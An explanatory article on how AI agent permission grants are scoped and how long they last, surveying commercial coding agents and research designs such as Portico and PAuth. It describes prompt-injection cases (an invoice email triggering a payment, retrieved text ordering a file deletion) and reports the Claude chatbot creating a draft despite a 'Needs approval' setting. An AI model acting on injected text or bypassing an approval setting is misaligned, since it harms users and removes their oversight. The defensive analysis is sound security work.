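# One-Time, Session, Task and Standing Permissions for AI Agents, and Whether Users Understand Them

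## What a permission grant is, and the five ways it can end

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying for a flight. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking such steps. The person's answer often covers more than the step on the screen, and may apply to every similar step for the rest of the conversation or the rest of the year. When people press "allow", do they know what they have allowed and when that permission ends?

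### From a tool call to a grant

A language model on its own only produces text. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use "agent" for systems that join a model to other software able to run external tools. That surrounding software, called the harness, handles permissions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, say its parts include the list of available actions, the memory, the software that handles credentials and the points where the agent waits for approval.

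A single action goes roughly like this. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the mail-search tool with the words "Lisbon conference". The harness checks for a recorded permission that covers the call. If there is one, it runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. Otherwise, it shows the user a permission prompt, a question with choices such as "allow once", "always allow" and "deny". The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets the model choose the tool and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't prescribe a particular form of prompt.

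Pressing the button and creating the grant are separate things, though they happen at the same instant. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call the press an approval, meaning an explicit confirmation from the user. They use "grant" to mean giving the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. The grant stays on record after the press, and the harness may use it hours later, when the user is looking at something else.

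Written out in full, a grant has five fields.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who may act | This assistant, but no helper agent that it starts |
| Which action | Search and read, but not send or delete |
| On what | Messages in the travel folder |
| Under which conditions | Only on weekdays |
| Until when | Until the booking is complete |

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe nearly the same thing as an "authorization envelope", a record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time window, and of how far the agent may pass its authority on. They point out that a user who types "summarize and send the report" has given a goal but has not set any of these limits in a form that software can check. A prompt reading "Allow access to email?" is only slightly better, because it specifies the action and the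 object loosely, and when the permission ends depends on what the button means.

### Breadth and lifetime

A grant's action, object and conditions set its breadth, meaning which tools, files, recipients or amounts it covers. Its lifetime is how long it lasts, defined by the event that ends it. Scope means breadth and lifetime together. The two vary independently. For example, permission to read a folder of tax documents could end when a single task is finished or last until the user revokes it.

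| | Once | Always |
|---|---|---|
| One file | The agent reads last year's return a single time | The agent can read that return at any time, including later edits |
| All files | The agent runs one search through the whole folder | The agent can read anything in the folder, including files the user adds later |

Reading one file once is the smallest of these grants, and reading all files always is the largest. The other two have no fixed order. A single search through every file can expose the entire folder to the model in a moment. Permanent access to one file exposes much less on the first day, but the exposure continues indefinitely. Which is worse depends on what is in the folder now and what the user adds later.

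*CreepScope* (2026), a study of the authority that agents keep after using it, separately scores how accurate a permission's scope is, when the agent receives it, and when the agent loses it. A system that grants each permission only when it is needed can still accumulate as much leftover authority as one that grants permissions carelessly, if it never revokes them.

### Five ending events

Five kinds of lifetime cover most of what agents offer.

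- A one-time grant ends when the single approved action has run.
- A session grant ends when the session ends, and each product defines a session in its own way.
- A task grant ends when the agent finishes the job the user asked for, or when the user abandons it.
- A time-window grant ends at a set time, whether or not the work is complete.
- A standing grant ends only when someone withdraws it.

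Withdrawal, or revocation, can in principle end any of these grants early. It is the only way a standing grant can end, yet research systems often omit it. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory and state, reports many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them while the agent runs or letting them expire over time.

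The events that end a grant are also less clear-cut than their one-line definitions. For example, a user might grant permission "once", for a single purchase, and the connection might drop before the shop confirms it. As Zhou and Zhang point out, the order may already have gone through, so an agent that tries again may buy a second item under the same approval.

"Session" is harder to define. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a session as a log of everything that has happened, stored outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last entry, so a session can span more than one sitting. Michael and Roesner saw a consequence of this when they tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in mid-2026. New sessions started without the permissions of earlier ones, but old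 sessions stayed in the app's history and still had their permissions when a user returned to them.

Software has difficulty detecting when a task has ended, a problem with its own research literature. Designers can also tie a permission to part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026), a paper on coding agents, proposes that a temporary permission expire when the subgoal that justified it ends. A time limit avoids the detection problem but runs independently of the work. Surapani and colleagues note that an access token, the digital credential that carries a permission, may still be valid after the task is over, or may expire partway through and force a new request.

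A standing grant also doesn't have to authorize any action directly. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the owner's long-term permission only lets the system issue a short-lived task permission for each round of a recurring job.

### Why the five do not form a ladder

Session, task and day permissions do not always run from shortest to longest, though users will naturally read a row of buttons that way. If a person keeps one chat open all day and gives the agent three jobs, the session outlasts every task. Anthropic, in a post that VentureBeat quoted, described long-running agents as working in discrete sessions, each of which begins with no memory of the one before. A task grant for a large programming job therefore has to span many sessions, and the agent may still have permission to read a folder with no memory of why the user gave it. Zhu and Cai accordingly distinguish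 how long a conversation, a task and authority last, and they treat durable permission as a different kind of risk from durable memory.

A one-day permission can be much longer or shorter than the task it covers. A booking might take twenty minutes, while a refund dispute might take three weeks. A one-time grant can also last for days. If a user approves an email on Monday for delivery on Friday, the approval has to stay valid for four days, during which the recipient's address may change or the user may reconsider.

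### One mailbox, five grants

Suppose Ana asks an assistant on Monday at 10:00 to book her a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The assistant asks for access to her email to find the dates and her frequent-flyer number. In this example, every type of permission lets the assistant read any message in the mailbox but not send or delete any. A session is one chat, "once" means one search, which the assistant runs immediately, and the time window is 24 hours. At 10:10 the assistant is still comparing flights. At 10:30 Ana opens a second chat. By 11:15 the booking is complete and the first chat is still open. The table shows whether the assistant may do any new reading at each point.

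| Grant | 10:10, same chat | 10:30, new chat | 11:15, booking complete, first chat | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | No | No | No | No |
| Session | Yes | No | Yes | No, unless she reopens the old chat and its permissions come back with it |
| Task | Yes | Only for work on this trip | No | No |
| Time-window | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she has withdrawn it |

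At 10:10 four of the five grants look identical, so Ana can't tell from what she sees in the first few minutes which of them she gave. The differences appear later. If she uses the second chat to look for a hotel in Lisbon, the task grant lets the assistant read her mail there, but the session grant does not. Forty-five minutes later, back in the first chat, only the session grant still lets it read her mail.

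The standing grant also covers more data over time. Ana gave the permission so the agent could find a frequent-flyer number, but it will also cover every new message in her mailbox next month, which might include a test result from a clinic or a letter from a lawyer.

A "no" in the table means only that the assistant may read nothing new. Zhou and Zhang stress that revoking access to a source blocks future reads, but that data the agent has already stored needs separate controls and information that has reached another party cannot be recalled. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of an agent that sends the user's address to a restaurant, fails to reserve a table, and tries another restaurant. The first restaurant still has the address. For Ana, even the one-time grant may leave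 the text of several messages in the chat's log, and a hotel that received her passport number will keep it under all five grants.

Withdrawing a permission in the middle of the work also creates a problem. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) described it for shared computers. If the owner of a file revokes someone's access while that person is using the file, letting them finish may be unacceptable, because the owner may have just realized that the file is sensitive. But cutting them off at once may ruin their work. A user faces the same problem when an assistant's access to a mailbox is withdrawn after it has booked a flight but before it has booked the hotel.

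### Why keep grants small, and why people widen them

The main argument for narrow, short grants is the principle of least privilege, from the same 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage an accident or error can do. The principle applies to how long a grant lasts as well as how much it covers, because no privileges are necessary once the job is complete. Ana's booking, for example, needs access to perhaps three messages for about an hour.

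A third party can cause an agent to misuse a permission. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent treats as an instruction. It passes the request to a helper agent without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading, and the helper, which has valid credentials, makes the payment. Security researchers call such planted instructions prompt injection. Applying the read-only limit to every agent in the chain would have stopped the payment. A shorter grant helps by reducing the number of hostile messages that can arrive while the permission is active.

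According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organizations settled for permissions by job role because it was impractical to reset an employee's access to the least privilege needed for every assignment. An agent's assignment arrives as text, so software can work out a new set of permissions each time. That removes much of the administrative work, but people must still answer repeated requests where the system needs their consent.

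Answering prompts is also a burden on users. If every grant were one-time, a booking that takes forty tool calls would require forty prompts. Michael and Roesner, citing earlier research on privacy fatigue, warn that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much. Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking for consent at every decision would fail as website cookie banners have, because people stop paying attention to a question they see too often. Surapani and colleagues add that too much re-asking produces broad "remember my approval" grants. A design that asks only for one-time grants by default can therefore lead a tired user to press "always" and give a standing grant instead.

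Most proposals therefore look for a middle course. Zhou and Zhang observe that several tool calls may carry out one user decision, and they suggest reusing an approval while new calls stay within that decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets permissions by stakes, with standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo and access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task. Both approaches seem sensible to designers of consumer products, but with either one, the user has to accept a grant that stays active without the user seeing it.

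Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on the user understanding it. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles also include "psychological acceptability", the idea that people make fewer mistakes when their mental image of what they want to protect matches the mechanism they have to use. If Ana gave a session grant and believes that it ended with the booking, she is wrong about its lifetime even if she understood its breadth. She won't get a later prompt that would reveal the mistake, because the grant is meant to spare her those prompts.

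## What approval buttons in current agents grant

Ana's assistant behaved the same way under four different grants for its first ten minutes, so she could not have learned which one she had given by watching it during that time. Users can often find out what they have granted from the vendor's documentation, which is most detailed for coding agents. These agents edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Consumer assistants with connected accounts differ because connecting an account is itself a standing grant.

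### The choices, product by product

Six products cover most of the range of approval options. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex is OpenAI's. GitHub's Copilot runs as a command-line program, Copilot CLI, and inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Android Studio, Google's editor for building phone apps, includes an agent based on its Gemini models. ChatGPT's agent mode is a browser agent, which operates a web browser on a remote computer.

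The table lists the choices that outlast a single action. The Claude Code and Copilot CLI rows follow Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation from October and November 2026, with storage details from GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. OpenAI's *Rules* and Google's *Manage agent permissions* date from May 2026, so Codex and Android Studio may have changed since. The VS Code rows come from Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, and the ChatGPT row from a hands-on test by Michael and Roesner. A repository is a project folder whose history a version-control program tracks.

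| Product and choice | What it covers | Where the rule is | How long it lasts | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "Yes, and don't ask again for: `npm test *`" | Commands that begin with `npm test` | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the repository | Survives a restart, but not a change of repository | `/permissions` |
| Claude Code: "don't ask again" for a file edit | File edits | Not in a settings file | Until the session ends | Ends with the session |
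| Codex: add a command to the allow list | Commands with the same opening words | `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` in the user's home folder | Survives a restart and a change of project | Edit the file and restart |
| Copilot CLI: "Yes, and approve TOOL for the rest of the running session" | Any use of that tool | In the running session | Until the program stops, even if the user resumes the session later | `/reset-allowed-tools` |
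| Copilot CLI: "don't ask again in this repo" | The approved tool | `~/.copilot/permissions-config.json` | Survives a restart, but not a change of repository | `/reset-allowed-tools` in that repository, or edit the file |
| Copilot CLI: permanent approval of a web address | The address's domain | `~/.copilot/settings.json` | Survives a restart and a change of project | Edit the list of allowed addresses |
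| VS Code: "This session" | An exact command or a wider match | VS Code approval rules | For the rest of the conversation | "Configure Auto Approve" |
| VS Code: "This workspace" | An exact command or a wider match | VS Code approval rules | For as long as the user keeps the rule, in that project | "Configure Auto Approve" |
| VS Code: "Always" | An exact command or a wider match | VS Code approval rules | Across future sessions | "Configure Auto Approve" |
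| Android Studio: "Always allow" | The permission and all related sub-tools | "Agent Permissions" settings | Google gives no end point or project limit | The same settings panel |
| ChatGPT agent mode | No permission choices for the remote browser | None | None | None |

The buttons for a single action are simpler. "Yes" in Claude Code and Copilot CLI approves one call, as does "Allow Once" in VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. An older Microsoft page, *Use tools in chat*, lists the same choice as "Allow", so adding "Once" is an improvement. Android Studio still uses "Allow", which Google recommends for "one-time tasks". That phrase could mean one tool call or every call in a task, and a task can include dozens of calls.

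### The same words, different grants

In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, don't ask again" creates a standing grant for the repository when the agent asks to run a command, but only a session grant when it asks to edit a file. If a programmer chooses it for both a file edit and `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the agent will run the tests in the next session without asking but will ask again about edits. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists both outcomes, so the difference is deliberate. A user who learned the meaning of the phrase from file edits would wrongly expect command approvals to end with the session.

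The scope of a saved command approval also differs between products. In Claude Code it applies only in the repository where it was given, but in Codex it applies to every project on the user's computer. A Codex user who saves an approval for a command in a hobby project has also approved it in a client's project. Copilot CLI's "don't ask again in this repo" is better wording because it includes where the permission applies.

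The meaning of "session" also varies, even between Copilot products. In Copilot CLI, a session approval lasts for one run of the program. If the user quits and resumes the same session the next day, Copilot asks for approval again. In VS Code, the corresponding approval lasts for the rest of the conversation. A programmer who uses both could reasonably expect the approvals to last equally long, since both products are called Copilot and both let people return to earlier work.

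Other products end session permissions at different points. According to Docker's *Permissions*, a resumed session in Docker's agent keeps its safety mode, the setting that determines which actions need approval, unless the user specifies a new one. Old Claude Cowork sessions also kept their permissions in Michael and Roesner's test. For Codex, a third-party guide on Mintlify describes session approvals that reset when the program restarts, though OpenAI's own pages are more authoritative where they cover the same behavior.

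A permission can therefore be limited to one conversation, one run of the program or one project. A user who opens one project in the morning, starts one chat and closes everything in the evening reaches all three limits at once. The difference appears only when the user resumes a chat, restarts the program or opens another project, which may be weeks after pressing the button.

### What counts as a match

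A saved rule also has to match the agent's next action. For shell commands, which are typed instructions that coding agents run, the harness mostly checks this by comparing the command's text with the rule's.

In Claude Code's rule `npm test *`, the asterisk stands for any further text, so the rule covers the test command with any options. Placing the asterisk earlier can make a rule much broader. The rule `git log *` lets the agent view a project's history, while `git *` allows every command of the version-control program git, including those that publish or discard work.

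Agents often join several commands on one line. Claude Code checks each part separately, and when the user chooses "don't ask again", it saves a rule for each part that needed approval, up to five rules at once. Codex also splits simple chains, and it applies the strictest result for any part to the whole line. In OpenAI's example, permission for `git add` does not allow a line that adds files and then tries to erase the whole disk. If a line uses more complicated shell features, Codex checks it against its rules as a single command.

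Text matching can still be too broad or too narrow. Some programs run other programs, and Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *` also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. A rule meant to allow downloads from GitHub with `curl` misses the same download if an option comes before the address. The effect of a command can also change while its text stays the same. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project contains at that moment, so approval of the command also covers tests that change after the user has inspected them.

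Copilot CLI's session approval is much broader than the request that prompts it. In GitHub's example, Copilot asks to delete one file with the command `rm ./this-file.txt`. If the user approves the tool for the session, Copilot can run any `rm` command without asking, including one that deletes everything in the current folder. The button mentions the tool, so its wording is accurate, but the user is looking at a request about one file and has to know that approving the tool covers every `rm` command.

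Android Studio groups permissions even more loosely. When a user grants a high-level permission such as writing files, the agent can use all the related sub-tools without separate prompts. This is convenient for a programmer who thinks of the permission as "let it edit my project", but "Always allow" then covers tools the user may never have seen in a prompt.

Agents differ in what one website approval covers. A Claude Code rule for `example.com` does not cover `api.example.com`, which needs a separate rule. When a user permanently approves one address, Copilot CLI saves the domain. According to GitHub (2026), VS Code's built-in browser tools use site-by-site approvals that the agent can't give on the user's behalf, and they allow low-risk actions by default. These rules don't necessarily confine an agent to the approved sites. Anthropic notes that an agent with general permission to run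 shell commands can reach any address through a program such as `curl`, whatever the rules for its web-fetching tool.

### Storage and removal

Where an agent saves an approval determines where it applies. Claude Code normally saves command approvals at the top of the repository, where they cover every subfolder and every worktree (an extra working copy of the same project). Codex saves them in the user's home folder. Copilot CLI applies tool approvals to one repository but permanent website approvals to all sessions, so a programmer who grants both during the same job can end up with only the website approval applying in other projects.

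Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system that limits where they can write and blocks network access. A saved "allow" rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without asking the user. Codex may suggest the rule itself, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggested opening words of the command carefully before accepting. OpenAI's own settings, described in *Running Codex safely*, include rules for viewing and listing proposed code changes, which are much narrower than permission for the whole GitHub program.

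In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that approvals can accumulate and persist across tasks and sessions. The approvals differ substantially in how much they allow and how long they last.

Removing a rule is easiest in Claude Code. The `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it comes from, and a removal takes effect at the agent's next tool call, even mid-job. Claude Code also reloads most settings when their files change. Codex reads its rules at startup, so deleting a line from the rules file may not take effect until the user restarts the program.

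Copilot CLI's `/reset-allowed-tools` withdraws permissions from the current session and clears saved tool approvals for the current location. Although its name suggests a full reset, it leaves in place approvals for other repositories and any permissions the user set with command-line options when starting the program. To remove approvals for other locations, the user has to know they exist and edit the file that stores them.

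### When software answers the prompt

Some buttons approve one action and also change who reviews later ones. Claude Code's prompt to approve running `npm test` can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". If the user chooses it, a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is acceptable, reviews all subsequent actions in place of the user.

Docker's agent has a similar switch on its confirmation prompts. Pressing B selects a mode that runs actions the software labels safe without asking, and pressing A selects one that runs nearly everything without asking. In VS Code, a choice that doesn't look like a permission can also remove the prompts. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, sessions in a separate worktree always use "Allow all", so a programmer might choose a worktree to keep the agent's edits apart from their own and also give up the prompts.

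Michael and Roesner tested how five products behave in practice: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They used new accounts in late May and early June 2026. Where the product allowed it, they granted access to an experimental Gmail account or a folder. They assigned tasks and repeated them in a new session under each available setting, then withdrew access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

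The products tended either to prompt users constantly or to prompt them rarely and give them little say in what happened. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode offered no permissions for the remote browser, where it used Gmail without the approval that chat mode required for the same action.

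The Claude chatbot was harder to interpret. It has three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They saw the same behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

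Michael and Roesner conclude that a language model was reviewing actions behind the setting. The log is good evidence that the product waived the approval but weaker evidence of how it did so, and a model's explanation of its own conduct isn't conclusive. The harm was small because the researchers had asked for the draft. But a user who chose "Needs approval" to see every draft first would have been wrong to rely on it, and the only way to be sure was to block the tool.

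Claude Cowork had the opposite problem, in that its permission to delete files lasted too long. The warning shown with the request led the researchers to expect the permission to end when they began a new task, but the old task kept it. They also found no way to withdraw folder access inside the app. As far as they could tell, a user had to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the program.

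Automatic review can be more transparent than this. Codex has an explicit setting for it, which is off by default and covers every tool in the session, with no way to choose it for individual tools. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the reviewing agent considers only actions that would otherwise need approval, and that the Codex app displays each review with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied". It is less clear whether users could predict the reviewing agent's decisions, since these depend on a model's judgment of risk and not on a rule the users chose.

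These tests covered two companies' products at one point in time, and both the products and their models have changed since. The software was closed, so the researchers could observe its behavior but not its code. The findings show that settings and behavior can differ, but they may no longer describe each product accurately.

### What research systems do differently

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026. They began with 30 candidates and dropped nine, mostly because these dealt with models that used no tools or with rules that were the same for every user. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source program. They classified each by how the user states a permission, how the software turns the permission into an internal rule, and how it checks the agent's actions against that rule.

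Their classification shows how unusual buttons are in the research. The counts below add up to 22 because one system offers two methods.

| How the user sets permissions | Research systems | Commercial agents tested |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets nothing | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary sentences | 6 | 0 |
| Labels that mark data as private or public | 3 | 0 |
| A fixed list of choices, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never" | 5 | 4 |
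| Rules in a set format | 2 | 0 |
| Any rule the user can program | 1 | 0 |

Replacing buttons with written permissions changes what users have to understand. For example, a user might write that an agent may share a passport number only with airlines. In several of the systems, a language model then translates that sentence into rules that software can check. The user may never see these rules, which might leave out a travel agency the user would have included or include a website that only resembles an airline's. In the five systems where users set nothing, a model predicts the appropriate permissions from the request and its context. Users then have no choice to misunderstand, but they see the limits only if the product displays them.

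Twelve of the 21 research systems reduce the work of setting permissions. Eleven express permissions in a formal notation with a precise meaning, and 12 check actions deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer. No system does all three, but Michael and Roesner think it is feasible because some already do two. The commercial agents showed few of these strengths and relied heavily on asking the user, which risks fatigue.

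The commercial agents are better than the research systems at letting users change their minds about permissions. Six research systems clearly let users edit or withdraw a permission, but two of them allow it only between sessions, so users can't make changes while a long session is running. Two more systems learn from the user's decisions to allow or deny an action but provide no way to undo what they have learned. Most of the commercial agents let users change their settings over time, with Claude Cowork's folder access as the main exception. The difference probably arises because researchers usually test prototypes on tasks too short for users to reconsider a permission, while companies have customers who use their products repeatedly.

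### Advice on saved rules

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 design decisions from building a harness called Crewroom and trying ten others. Its main advice on standing grants, the kind an "always allow" button creates, is to show what a rule covers before saving it, and to save it only in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode, because a model that can edit its own permissions can give itself more. Joshi's test is to attempt the edit with the agent's file tools and from its shell, in every mode, and confirm that each attempt fails.

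Crewroom passed this item, but this is modest evidence because Joshi both built and graded the harness, and no users took part. The overall results were not flattering, though, as 11 of the 30 items held, 14 did not, and five went untested.

Claude Code follows the advice about display closely, offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the choice would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action just once. Joshi similarly says that on phones, where the screen may be too small to show a rule's description, "always allow" should count as a single approval.

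The file that holds the rules is less completely protected. Codex makes any `.codex` folder inside the project read-only to the agent under its default sandbox, and Claude Code treats its `.claude` folder as a protected path. But both products also have modes that remove these protections along with the prompts. A rule an agent adds in such a mode could still be in the file after the user turns prompts back on. Anthropic tells people to use its version only in isolated environments, which limits the danger if they follow the instruction.

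Joshi and OpenAI disagree about rules that let a command leave the sandbox. Joshi wants each rule to match only one exact command, and accepts that users will see more prompts as a result. OpenAI lets a rule match any command that starts with the same words. OpenAI's approach is easier to work with, but Joshi's is easier to understand because the user grants only the command shown on the screen.

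A session approval needs a limit too. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Its prompt offers "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny". If the user allows an action for the session, the software copies the limits from the rule that triggered the prompt. For example, if that rule confines file changes to the project folder, so does the session approval. In Copilot CLI, by contrast, approving `rm` for the session allows every use of the command, even if the agent asked to delete only one file.

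Even when a grant copies the original limits, the user may not have seen them. The prompt may concern one file while the rule behind it covers the whole project folder, so "Allow this session" can grant more than the action on the screen. Pan and colleagues ran their experiments without users and automatically approved every permission request that a skill had declared, so they did not test how people interpret the button.

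### What inspection leaves unknown

Claude Code's label "don't ask again for: `npm test *`" shows which commands the permission covers, but not which repository it applies to or how long it lasts. The permission applies only in one repository and remains after the user closes the window. A programmer who expects it to work in every project would find out at the next unexpected prompt, but one who expects it to end when the window closes might never notice the mistake.

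Records of button presses have the same limitation, and they don't always reflect a decision. Before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file edit approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. Conversely, the "Allow this session" button for file edits in Codex for VS Code did not work until a fix tied the approval to exact file paths, according to development notes preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. Users who pressed the button before then and kept seeing prompts had some reason to conclude that "session" meant "once".

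Researchers can learn what an approval button permits by inspecting the agent, and how often people press it from approval rates. But they need to ask users how long they think the permission lasts.

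## Grants that end with the task or at a set time

None of the longer-lasting permissions in those six products ends when the agent finishes the job. A task grant does, so in principle it fits least privilege better than a session or standing grant. The agent keeps its access while it needs it, and the user answers one prompt instead of forty. But someone has to define the task, the actions it needs and when it is over, whereas software can easily detect that a program has closed or a set time has arrived.

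### Who says what the task needs

The user does the least work if a language model infers the permissions from the request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this on 100 synthetic office requests, using a list of 15 possible permissions and an answer key for each request. A small model trained for the purpose withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld too much in 11% but granted too much in 42%. The author had set a standard for real use in advance, and one of its requirements was that a model withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the full standard at any of six settings.

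Stronger models also make both errors. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions the work needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't, so making a model more cautious or more generous would not fix the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which ten frontier models made more errors when requests were incomplete or tasks were not clearly defined, as is often the case with ordinary requests.

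*CAPMAS* (2026) reports a better figure. Its model chose exactly the right set of tools for about 91% of requests, from a catalogue of 3,176 tools. However, the requests were synthetic, and the model had trained on the whole catalogue. A company could train a model this way for its own services, but choosing the right tools is harder when a user connects a new app every month, because the model won't have trained on that app's tools.

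An application can declare the permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang describe tool definitions that list these permissions and carry the provider's signature. The declaration is fixed, and people can inspect it before the agent starts. But it has to cover everything the tool might be used for, so a travel tool would declare access to payments even when the user only wants to compare fares.

An attacker may also write the declaration. *Aletheia* (2026) examines the instruction files that coding agents read when they open a project, which an attacker can use to request excessive permissions. Its software removes one declared permission, reruns the task and checks whether the result still passes its tests. If it does, the task didn't need that permission. This is a sensible check for code, but few household tasks have tests to run.

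The third option is for a person to list the permitted actions in advance. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested such lists in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a report, and text that the agent retrieves tells it to delete the file. Five small open models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. Hagverdiyev sent the same request for each action to services with different permissions. With broad permissions, 1,649 of the actions went through, but none did when the service allowed only the actions on the task's list.

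That result shows that software can enforce a list, but the person who wrote the lists had also designed the scenarios. A user planning a trip doesn't know beforehand which websites the agent will need. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that users write ordinary instructions, which software turns into structured rules that a person can inspect. Users wouldn't have to write the rules themselves, but they would still need to understand them.

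A list of actions also doesn't show when the task is over. Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions covers how a turn ends, where a turn is the work between a user's message and when the harness returns control. A turn can end because the agent finished, the user pressed Stop, the agent reached a step or spending limit, or something failed. The harness can get this wrong, for example by recording an error as "completed", or by mistaking an introductory sentence for the agent's closing message and stopping the work early.

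Even a correctly recorded turn is not the same as a task, because one task can take several turns. If Ana reads the assistant's report and replies "take the later flight instead", she has started a second turn of the same task.

### One coding task, step by step

*Lingering Authority* avoids much of this uncertainty by requiring a written contract before the agent starts. The contract lists what the agent may use at first, what it may ask for later, what it may never have, and which events end a temporary permission. A program called Portico sits between the model and its tools and enforces the contract.

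In the paper's main example, the agent must add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) to one file and carry it through to another.

1. At the start, the agent may use `src/api.py`, the file with the tests for it, and the command that runs those tests.
2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. Portico refuses because the contract forbids that file, and no request from the agent can change this.
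3. The agent asks for access to `src/serialization.py`, the second file. The contract lists it as a possible extension, so Portico agrees. The request doesn't open the file. It gives the agent a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that grant.
4. The agent reads and edits the second file through its handles.
5. The tests pass. Portico withdraws the handles, and the agent is back to the files it had at the start.
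6. The agent tries an old handle again, and Portico refuses. The file's name and contents may still be in the conversation, but the agent can't open or change the file without a new grant.

The fifth step depends on who reports that the work is finished. Portico accepts a test result because it launched the test itself. It also accepts an event from the workflow management software or a withdrawal by an authenticated person. It ignores the agent's own statement that a subgoal is complete, because an agent that has read hostile text could otherwise keep a permission by claiming to need it.

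The paper compares Portico with a version that gives the same permissions at the same moments but never withdraws them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. Portico refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten. This result was nearly guaranteed because the versions differ only in whether they withdraw permissions, but it confirms that the mechanism works and that, without it, the agent can still use access that should have ended.

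Closing permissions early can keep agents from finishing their work. In one set of 42 runs on real software projects, agents finished 31 under Portico and all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some contracts ended a permission too soon or gave no way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask again. In a set of tasks that often needed extra files, agents succeeded 87% of the time when they could ask for extensions and 21% of the time with only their starting permissions.

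These contracts suit programming, where a test can mark the end of a subgoal. The paper doesn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. The agent in the example keeps its access to the first file after the tests pass, because the contract grants that access for the whole job.

### The task text as the permission

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, an alternative to OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" screens. With OAuth, a bank can ask whether an agent may make transfers, but the permission isn't limited to, for example, a single $100 transfer to Bob. PAuth limits permission to the operations that the user's current request implies, including the amounts and recipients.

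Suppose the user writes that if the balance on a Citi credit card is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs this text digitally, so the agent can't alter it, and each bank receives a copy. At Chase, a language model translates the sentence into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the one call that Chase should expect:

transfer to the Citi card, amount = balance ÷ 4, only if balance > 1,000

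The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signature that records where the number came from, and the agent passes both to Chase. Chase checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, and calculates a payment of $300. If the agent requests $301, or $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user whether to allow that exact payment. The user never has to grant general permission to make transfers.

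Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. All 100 legitimate tasks ran without a further question when the researchers spelled out every detail, compared with 71 under the original wording. One original request was to update next month's rent payment, with nothing in the text to indicate the new amount.

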